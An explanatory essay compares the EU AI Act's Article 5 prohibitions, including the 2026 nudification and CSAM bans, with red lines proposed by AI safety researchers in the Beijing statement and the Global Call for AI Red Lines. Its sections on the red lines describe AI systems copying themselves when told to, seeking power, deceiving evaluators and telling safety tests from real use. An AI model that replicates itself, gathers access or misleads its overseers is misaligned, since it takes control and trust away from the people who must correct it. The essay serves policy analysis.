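# AI safety researchers' red lines and the EU AI Act's banned practices

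## What Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems face few or no duties, "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The bans also apply to companies outside the EU if they sell into it or if someone there uses their system's output. Since 2024, groups of AI safety researchers have asked governments for a different set of prohibitions, meant to prevent catastrophe, and people call both lists "red lines".

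A red line is a prohibition on an AI use, capability or behaviour that its proponents consider too dangerous to permit at all. (Behaviour means what a system itself does, such as copying itself to another computer, rather than what people do with it.) A *use prohibition* bans applying AI to a given purpose or in a given setting, whatever else the system can do. For example, an employer may not run emotion-recognition software on staff, but a clinic may run the same software on patients. A *capability prohibition* bans systems that can do a given thing, whether or not anyone uses them for it. An example would be a law against releasing any model that can design a nerve agent. An *outcome prohibition* bans causing a specified harmful result, whatever the design or intent, such as a rule that no AI system may black out a power grid.

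The term "red lines" came into EU policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the group's 52 members from companies, universities and civil society in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting the red lines. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that industry's representatives, with some allies, insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead. His account comes from the losing side of the argument, but the draft that the group put out for comment in December 2018 does show that the list once combined threats to rights with catastrophic risks. It included covert AI systems, the mass scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and "longer-term concerns" such as general AI that improves itself without supervision.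 Article 5 of the Act bans social scoring but does not list self-improving AI.

### The eight original practices

Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Nearly all of them ban placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. Placing a system on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, paid or free, so a developer can break Article 5 before any customer has used the product. The Act exempts research and testing before release, so building a system does not in itself break Article 5. Military use is also exempt.

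Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each ban applies only when all of its conditions are met. A system that doesn't meet them all will often still count as high-risk and carry that category's duties. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and guide courts in interpreting it, give the reasons for the bans. Recital 28 gives the general reason, which the European Commission restates in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026): these practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values".

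The ban on **harmful manipulation**, in point (a), requires the most proof. An authority must show that the technique is either subliminal, working beneath a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

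A lender's chatbot that poses as a fellow borrower and talks users into loans they cannot repay would meet all the conditions. The pose is deceptive, the users would not have borrowed without it, and ruinous debt is plausibly significant harm. A shop's chatbot that invents a countdown to sell socks may meet the conditions on technique and distortion, but it does not cause significant harm, so it falls under consumer law instead. The Bundesnetzagentur gives more serious examples, such as chatbots that promote self-harm.

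Point (a) applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's "objective" or only its "effect", and under recital 29 nobody needs to have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is harder to interpret, because Article 5 does not settle whose purpose counts when a manipulative technique emerges from training without any designer asking for it, which could well happen with modern chatbots. Point (a) is also not purely a ban on use, despite its reputation, because it applies only if the technique causes harm or is likely to.

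**Exploiting vulnerabilities** is banned in point (b). As in point (a), the authority must show distorted behaviour and significant harm. It must also show that the system exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it need not show a hidden or deceptive technique. An AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges would qualify. The Bundesnetzagentur gives human dignity as the reason for both bans, because the systems reduce people to tools for somebody else's ends.

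Point (c) covers **social scoring**, which means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The ban applies only where the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A welfare agency would break the ban if it estimated fraud risk from claimants' skin colour, but a bank could normally score applicants on their repayment record. The ban covers companies as well as the state, and its aims include equal access to services and protection against discrimination.

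**Crime prediction** is banned under point (d) when a system assesses the risk that a person will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The ban rests on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done (recital 42). The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places rather than people.

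The ban on **face scraping**, in point (e), has the fewest conditions. Nobody may sell or use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database through untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV, and the ban applies without proof of harm. The Bundesnetzagentur adds that respecting a website's opt-out file does not make the collection targeted, and that people who post their own photographs have not, by doing so, agreed to be included in such a database. Recital 43 justifies the ban by citing the "feeling of mass surveillance" and the threat to privacy.

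**Emotion recognition** is banned in workplaces and educational institutions under point (f), except for medical or safety reasons. According to recital 44, the systems are unreliable because expressions of emotion vary between cultures and even within one person, and employees and pupils have so little power that they can hardly refuse. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its agents' anger, but it may use a system that detects fatigue, which counts as a physical state rather than an emotion.

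**Biometric categorisation**, in point (g), covers systems that use a person's face, voice or other bodily data to infer their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban applies only to systems that categorise people individually, not to those that analyse a crowd as a whole. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets is also exempt. The concern is discrimination based on traits that people never disclosed.

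In points (d) to (g), the ban on putting a system into service applies only to doing so "for this specific purpose". The same emotion-recognition software can therefore be legal in one building and illegal in another. These points prohibit particular uses rather than the software itself, which matters for the comparison with the researchers' lists.

### Live facial recognition by police

Point (h) bans only the use of "real-time remote biometric identification", and only when it is by or for law enforcement. Such a system matches people at a distance against a database, without significant delay and typically without their taking part. The ban applies in any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, including privately owned places such as shopping centres. Companies may still sell the equipment, and point (h) does not cover later searches of recorded footage.

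The reasons in recital 32 are that such systems affect the private life of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and may discourage people from assembling in public. Errors can also affect some groups more than others, depending on age, ethnicity, gender or disability, and an officer acting on a live match has little time to check it.

Point (h) then allows the practice where it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

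- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in an annex to the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

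Article 5 also sets procedural limits on these exceptions (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases, police may start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data. No decision with adverse legal effects on a person may be based on the match alone.

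Police can do none of this unless their Member State passes a law that permits it. The state can permit less than the Act does, or nothing.

Point (h) is hardly a red line by the definition above. It works more like a licensing regime in which refusal is the default. Article 5's ban on face scraping, which has no exceptions, is better evidence that governments can draw hard lines around AI.

### Fines and enforcement

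Breaches of Article 5 carry the heaviest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026) and the lower for smaller businesses (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*, 2026). The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A large company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €3.5 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000.

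The prohibitions applied from February 2025, but those sums were theoretical for a year and a half because, by the European Commission's account, the rules for enforcing the prohibitions applied only from 2 August 2026. Three kinds of authority now enforce them, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model (a model that can perform many different tasks and on which other systems are built), as well as systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National authorities cover everything else, including most uses of AI by police forces, employers and schools.

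In late November 2026, 81 Members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the newest ban, on AI nudification tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium had chosen a likely regulator, but its parliament had not scheduled a vote on the law appointing it.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about whether companies comply. The first prominent test of the Act's enforcement concerns incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act covers those incidents at all, it does so through its separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

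### The bans added in 2026

When the Commission consulted Member States in May 2025, most saw no reason to change Article 5. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025, a package of amendments to the Act, didn't change the list of banned practices either. Then users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, and political opinion shifted within weeks. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new bans date from March 2026, when the Council (the Member States' governments) and the Parliament each added one to its negotiating position. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the bans law, and they have applied since 2 December 2026.

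Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, or edits that don't alter the exposure or the nature of the activity, such as changing the background of an existing picture. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and does not require an identifiable victim, because lawmakers meant it to include wholly synthetic material. It exempts cases where national law recognises a defence, such as police investigations or testing whether a system will produce the material.

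Paragraph 1a then limits both bans, and accounts of it differ. The Brussels Times describes a prohibition on AI systems that generate such images, which would seem to outlaw any image generator capable of a nude. Euronews (2026) reported in May that all providers would have to prove their systems safe by 2 December. The regulation itself is more exact. A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the ban in either of two situations:

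- "that generation or manipulation is the intended purpose of the AI system"; or
- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", *and* the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

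The ban applies to any system made for a prohibited purpose, regardless of its safeguards. It also applies to a system whose prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, but only if the system lacks adequate safeguards. An app advertised for undressing strangers in pictures is illegal however many filters it has. A general image generator that could produce the same pictures is legal if its safeguards are adequate and illegal otherwise. A system that would need substantial re-engineering to produce them is legal even without safeguards.

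It is hard to define what counts as adequate. Recital 12 of the amending regulation, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces, lists possible measures: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. That standard will change as the technology does, and it will be hardest to apply to models that anyone can download. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 5, and removing a downloaded model's filter may take only minutes. Such a model's legality could depend on whether removing the filter is a "significant technical modification", a phrase on which no court has yet ruled.

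Deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system professionally, break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental output does not count. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph does not breach Article 5, though they may commit a crime under national law. In such cases the Act can apply only to the provider, which helps explain why the provider's test depends so heavily on what the system can do.

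That test brings Article 5 close to a capability prohibition, and the text itself uses the word "capabilities". In the second situation, the ban can apply even if nobody wants the images or has made one outside testing. An authority would ask what the system can readily produce and what prevents it from doing so, much as a safety evaluator would ask whether a chatbot can give usable instructions for a weapon. None of the eight original bans contains a test of this kind.

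The ban deliberately stops short of prohibiting a capability. Recital 12 states that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A company may train, keep and study a model that can produce the forbidden material, but may sell or otherwise release it only once the safeguards work. This is probably the only workable rule for image generators, since a model that can draw both people and nudes can hardly be made unable to combine the two. But the rule depends entirely on safeguards, and a regulator who doubted that any safeguard would hold would want the capability itself off the market.

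Adding further bans to Article 5 requires a new legislative act. The European Commission would consider proposing one only if a new or emerging practice undermined EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter, and other EU law left a gap. One Member State has suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that existing legislation seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and marked the idea for further monitoring.

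## The Beijing statement of March 2024

Several of the rules that AI scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024 would remove a capability from the market entirely. The rules come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, according to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That meeting recommended defining red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The second meeting,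 in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a list of red lines.

The series' page marks 25 people as signatories of the Beijing statement, while the newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24. They include Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and a third Turing Award winner, Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed, so the statement had more support from China's AI industry than from America's.

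The nonprofit Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' presence as "tacit official endorsement". Neither their enthusiasm nor their presence amounts to a commitment, and no signatory represented the Chinese government. However, concern about losing control of AI did reach people close to the leadership. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that year that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control,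 a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct or shut down an AI system.

### The five red lines

The signatories compare their task to that of the scientists and governments who cooperated to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out a first list of five red lines, which later meetings would extend. The wording differs from line to line, and a regulator would need different evidence for each.

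The first line, on **autonomous replication or improvement**, rules out any system that would "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it applies to a model that designs and trains its own successor. This is a capability prohibition, because a system crosses the line once it could act alone, even if it never does. Copying a file takes no intelligence, but the system needs access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to a computer that can run them. A model that complies on a locked-down server could therefore cross the line on a machine with open internet access.

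The red line on **power seeking** covers only what a system does. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a system that could take over a company's servers complies unless it does so. "Unduly" is hard to interpret. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, may need access to a customer database to do its job. An agent that gives itself administrator rights for possible later use has probably crossed the line. The statement includes no test for cases in between.

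Under the **weapons** red line, no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Specialists call this kind of help CBRN uplift, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers measure it by comparing what people can do with and without the system, so a model that only repeats what any library holds adds little. By 2026, IDAIS scientists were citing controlled studies in which AI helped substantially with virology protocols, beyond what the internet alone provides, according to the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The red line makes no exception for states, so read literally, it would bar a nuclear power's own weapons laboratory from using such a system.

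The line on **cyberattacks** rules out any system that could "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It doesn't cover a model that only advises a human hacker. Human approval makes no difference, so a government's autonomous cyberweapon would cross the line even if a minister had ordered the attack. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) notes that AI models broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, so systems probably have much of this ability already.

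Finally, the line on **deception** protects the tests for the other four. It rules out any system that could "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it can cross those four lines, or how likely it is to do so. The line doesn't cover lies to consumers, which are closer to the manipulation that Article 5 addresses. It is also the hardest line to test, because a system that could consistently fool its evaluators would also pass their test for deception. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of a report backed by more than 30 governments, lists models that learned to distinguish safety tests from real use. This is well short of consistent deception, but it makes every good test result less reassuring.

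The organisers and Russell describe the list in ways that don't quite match its text. The organisers' press release presents all five lines as a ban on developing systems that *can* do these things, but on power seeking the text forbids only actions. China Daily quotes Russell as speaking of "behavioral red lines", things "you definitely don't want the systems to do".

The difference matters for a model that could copy itself but whose developer has trained it never to try. Russell's description would allow the developer to sell it after showing that the training holds, while the words "be able to" would prohibit the sale. Russell's version is more practical because many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, the skills needed to break into a computer can also be used to find the flaws its owner needs to fix. But his version requires predicting how a system will behave everywhere,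 which is harder to test than what it can do in a laboratory.

### How governments would enforce the lines

Enforcement would start with national registers. The signatories want governments to "immediately" require registration of AI models and training runs (the computations that produce models) above some threshold of computing power or capability, though they give no figure. A government would then know who was building the most advanced systems within its borders, and would have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The signatories also want national regulators to adopt requirements that match a common global standard.

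The signatories would put pressure on countries through trade, making access to global markets depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met the standard. The auditors would judge a country's regulations rather than individual models, so a careful company could presumably lose foreign customers because its government had legislated badly. The signatories do not say who would conduct the audit, or why a country with a large market of its own would submit to it. They leave longer-term enforcement to multilateral institutions that do not yet exist.

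Developers would have the burden of proving that their systems are safe, and would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed" through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A drug company faces a similar burden before it can sell a medicine. If nobody knew whether a new model could replicate, its developer would have to wait. Current industry practice does not fit this rule well. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) points out that companies often test for dangerous capabilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe. Testers may find nothing because they did not try hard enough.

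Under the Beijing statement, AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. A company with a budget of $9 billion would spend at least $3 billion. The statement does not define safety research, so that company could count much ordinary product work, such as making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably. The statement also does not repeat the 2023 demand for immediate shutdown, and it sets no penalty for a developer whose system crosses a red line.

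### Measuring replication and self-improvement

The signatories knew their red lines were not yet ready for use, and asked for methods to "operationalize" them before AI systems came close to crossing them. Published tests for replication set very different thresholds, although it looks like the easiest line to test, since a copy either runs or doesn't. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reused the replication line in 2025.

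Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two freely downloadable models, when given suitable tools and told to replicate, often started a second running copy of themselves. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute divided the task into parts, such as renting computing power, extracting a model's weights and staying online. The best models at the time could do many of these but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Those models are now far behind the best, so their failures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

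By Fudan's standard, AI systems could already replicate in 2024, but a regulator who cared only about copies that survive in the outside world could have concluded otherwise. The Beijing wording fits either standard. Because the Fudan experimenters told the models to copy themselves, their result shows that the models had the skill to do it, but not whether a system would do it without permission. Whether a system could copy itself without permission depends largely on the security controls around it.

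Self-improvement is harder to define, because AI systems take over the work of building AI in small pieces. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write faster kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He expects it to help China pursue its own form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A model that writes faster kernels for training its successor helps build a better AI system, but hardly anyone would call this a catastrophe.

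The requirement of "explicit human approval and assistance" in the Beijing statement is meant to separate harmless steps from dangerous ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers how AI would come to automate AI research. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project under their direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles alone.

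Before the last of these stages, companies can easily satisfy the wording, because people both approve the work and help with it. Once AI runs the whole cycle, a manager can still approve each new model, but nobody assists. A system that needs only approval already has the ability the red line forbids. Read literally, the red line therefore bans fully automated AI research even where a company's board has agreed to it.

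I doubt regulators could hold companies to that reading, since people will withdraw from the work by degrees.

One professor in the study predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove humans. People can also keep formally approving changes they no longer have time to read. A workable rule would have to specify who approves a change and what they must examine first, and the Beijing text specifies neither.

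### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues held their 40-to-60-minute interviews in August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The sample was not random, and the team used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts by position. The study is therefore a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

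Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good response. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments. This is looser than a ban, so a ban might have had even less support.

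One forecasting researcher objected that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. For example, a law could ban any model that scored above 80% on a test of research engineering. Inspectors could check the score, but a model might pass 80% through practice on similar tasks and never produce a useful idea. Another model at 75% might greatly speed up research when thousands of copies worked together. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would target the danger more directly, but inspectors would not know what to check.

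Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intolerable surveillance, or feared that an early limit would block useful work and a late one would achieve nothing. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. This points to a weakness in the Beijing plan, because restricting market access has little effect on a model that nobody sells, although a register of training runs could still reveal it.

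Supporters of red lines say it is difficult to specify everything that people want from AI. Russell argues that governments can at least list what they definitely do not want, and require developers to show before release that their systems won't do it. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because they are crude but everyone can see what they require. World Economic Forum (2025) adds that a good red line should be clear, measurable and the same everywhere. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, and meeting it should require companies to improve their safety engineering rather than just filter outputs.

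The objection about measurement does not defeat this case. Speed limits also use a proxy for danger, and they work because speed and danger are closely related. But traffic authorities have decades of accident records, and nobody has comparable data linking AI test scores to catastrophe. Better tests would not settle everything either. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, warns that verification cannot remove all the politics from technology, including from decisions about where to place red lines.

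### The later meetings

The Venice meeting in September 2024 partly addressed the measurement problem. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", measurable levels of capability indicating that a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the system is safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists responded to growing evidence of AI deception by calling for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, which is closer to Russell's emphasis on behaviour. The London meeting in April 2026 concentrated on people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces, asks for a legal compact under which models above a set level of cyber capability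 would face testing and a delayed release, though the delay need not be permanent. It also says that frontier systems could already exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, two years after the same group said in Beijing that no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks alone.

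## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 to 2026

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The signatories of the four-paragraph petition ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

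Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI policy; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", and, in a separate paragraph, of losing control over AI. They do not mention human extinction. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director and one of the two lead organisers, later explained that the word "extinction" would have kept most of the former heads of state from signing.

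More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, according to the campaign's announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026 the count on the campaign's site had risen to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Several signatories work at the American companies missing from the Beijing statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals, and their employers did not sign. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation.

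Other signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and two politicians who worked on the EU AI Act. Brando Benifei was one of the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Sergey Lagodinsky negotiated it for the Greens. Both helped to shape Article 5 and still want an international agreement, so they evidently see no conflict between the Act's bans and international red lines.

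Such a broad coalition required loose wording. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he signed although he could not "fully endorse the word 'soon'" in the claim that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities.

### Ten examples and no endorsement

The petition contains no red lines. The organisers leave the wording to future talks between scientists and diplomats, and say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Segerie wrote that including even one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team was too unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good.

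The site does offer examples, in two groups. As of July 2026, six concerned how people use AI:

- giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or other critical command decisions;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human;
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors;
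- persuasion beyond the level of human experts, when someone uses it to manipulate large populations at once.

Four more concerned what the campaign calls AI behaviours:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- the deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction;
- the development or deployment of systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
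- the development of systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

Soon after the launch, the list had eight entries, four in each group. The organisers later added children's safety and superhuman persuasion to the group on uses, and expanded the entry on cyberattacks. The entry on children also calls for impact assessments and continuous monitoring, which are ordinary regulatory duties rather than prohibitions.

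Several of the uses resemble the practices banned in Article 5, which already covers social scoring, child sexual abuse material and part of what the campaign means by mass surveillance. The organisers cite the Act's "unacceptable risk" tier and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance as evidence that red lines on AI already exist. All 193 UNESCO members adopted the recommendation, but it is not binding, so their unanimity is weak evidence that they would accept an enforceable ban.

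The examples on behaviour are further from Article 5. The campaign defines this group as covering "what the AI systems can do", and most of the four examples prohibit capabilities. Their wording also differs from the Beijing statement's in ways that would matter to a regulator. The campaign's example on self-improvement requires only human authorisation, while the Beijing statement also requires human assistance, so the campaign's version would permit fully automated AI research that a company's board had approved. The campaign's example on weapons is stricter, because it covers systems that merely "facilitate" their development, while the Beijing statement requires a substantial increase in ability. Read literally, the campaign's wording could cover a model that helps a chemist find a relevant journal article.

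The expanded cyber entry has a different problem, because defenders partly determine whether a model crosses the line. The entry covers attacks that exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, faster than defenders can systematically fix them. A model that was legal while companies patched quickly could become illegal if they slowed down.

The same worry can also lead to either kind of rule. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses impersonation as an example. A rule on use forbids people to make a system pose as a human. A rule on behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not do so even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it. The second rule gives much better protection if the developer can meet it, but the essay expresses doubt that developers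 of today's large language models can. On whether they could prove that such a system will stay within a red line, it says "probably they cannot". If so, a government that insisted on proof would have to keep the leading models off the market, which the signatories from OpenAI and Anthropic are very unlikely to have intended.

### Six domains and a treaty

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months. They report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" each time:

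- CBRN uplift
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is some evidence that specialists agree, though "independently" overstates it, because one campaign convened the meetings on one theme. The results also varied more than the list suggests. One of the workshops was the Athens Roundtable, which met in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. Its report, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), has chapters on AI control of critical infrastructure and on human rights and justice, neither of which is among the six. Mass surveillance and social scoring are also missing from the six, although they remain on the site as examples. The campaign seems to have shifted its priorities towards catastrophic risks, with manipulation and children's safety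 as the main exceptions.

The organisers want a treaty with three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states. National governments would turn the list into domestic law, license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body would develop common tests and check whether systems from any company or country complied. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

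AI would be harder to inspect than uranium enrichment in at least one respect, because anyone with the weights of a finished model can copy them in minutes. Enrichment takes large plants and a physical material that inspectors can measure. Training the most advanced models still requires large data centres, so inspectors would have their best chance before and during training.

The petition's signatories ask for an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. On their website, the organisers set a more modest goal for that date, which would not itself create any enforceable red lines. They aim for either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers of willing countries open negotiations on a treaty.

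### Objections and replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complained there that the Call did little more than ask governments to govern AI well. He invented three red lines, including a ban on deploying AI that threatens a substantial share of jobs. He argued that these would be terrible policies but had the same form as the campaign's examples. In his view, a red line needs a threshold that everyone can recognise and a drastic response when someone crosses it. He also expected conflict later because people had signed with very different rules in mind.

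Segerie replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still be useful. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a tolerable yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, and he cared more about having a limit than about its exact value. A technical body could work out the details after governments had agreed on the principle, and update them as the science changed.

He also pointed to thresholds that companies had already written. OpenAI's threshold covers a model that speeds up research so much that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a model reaches that threshold, the company's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Segerie conceded that negotiations might be painful, but thought the Call's 300 or so media mentions were "already pretty good", even if no policy followed.

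He is right about thresholds, but his reply does not address Habryka's point about the signatories. A former president who signed because of autonomous weapons has not agreed to stop AI research at OpenAI's threshold. Support for the Call shows that many prominent people want some prohibitions, but it is weak evidence of support for any particular one.

Another critic, the risk researcher David Manheim, argued in *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* (2026) that developers had already crossed most of the plausible lines and that nothing had happened. He retold a joke about officials who run short of water and move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign five feet down. Manheim wrote that red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and that each one people draw and then ignore makes the next less credible.

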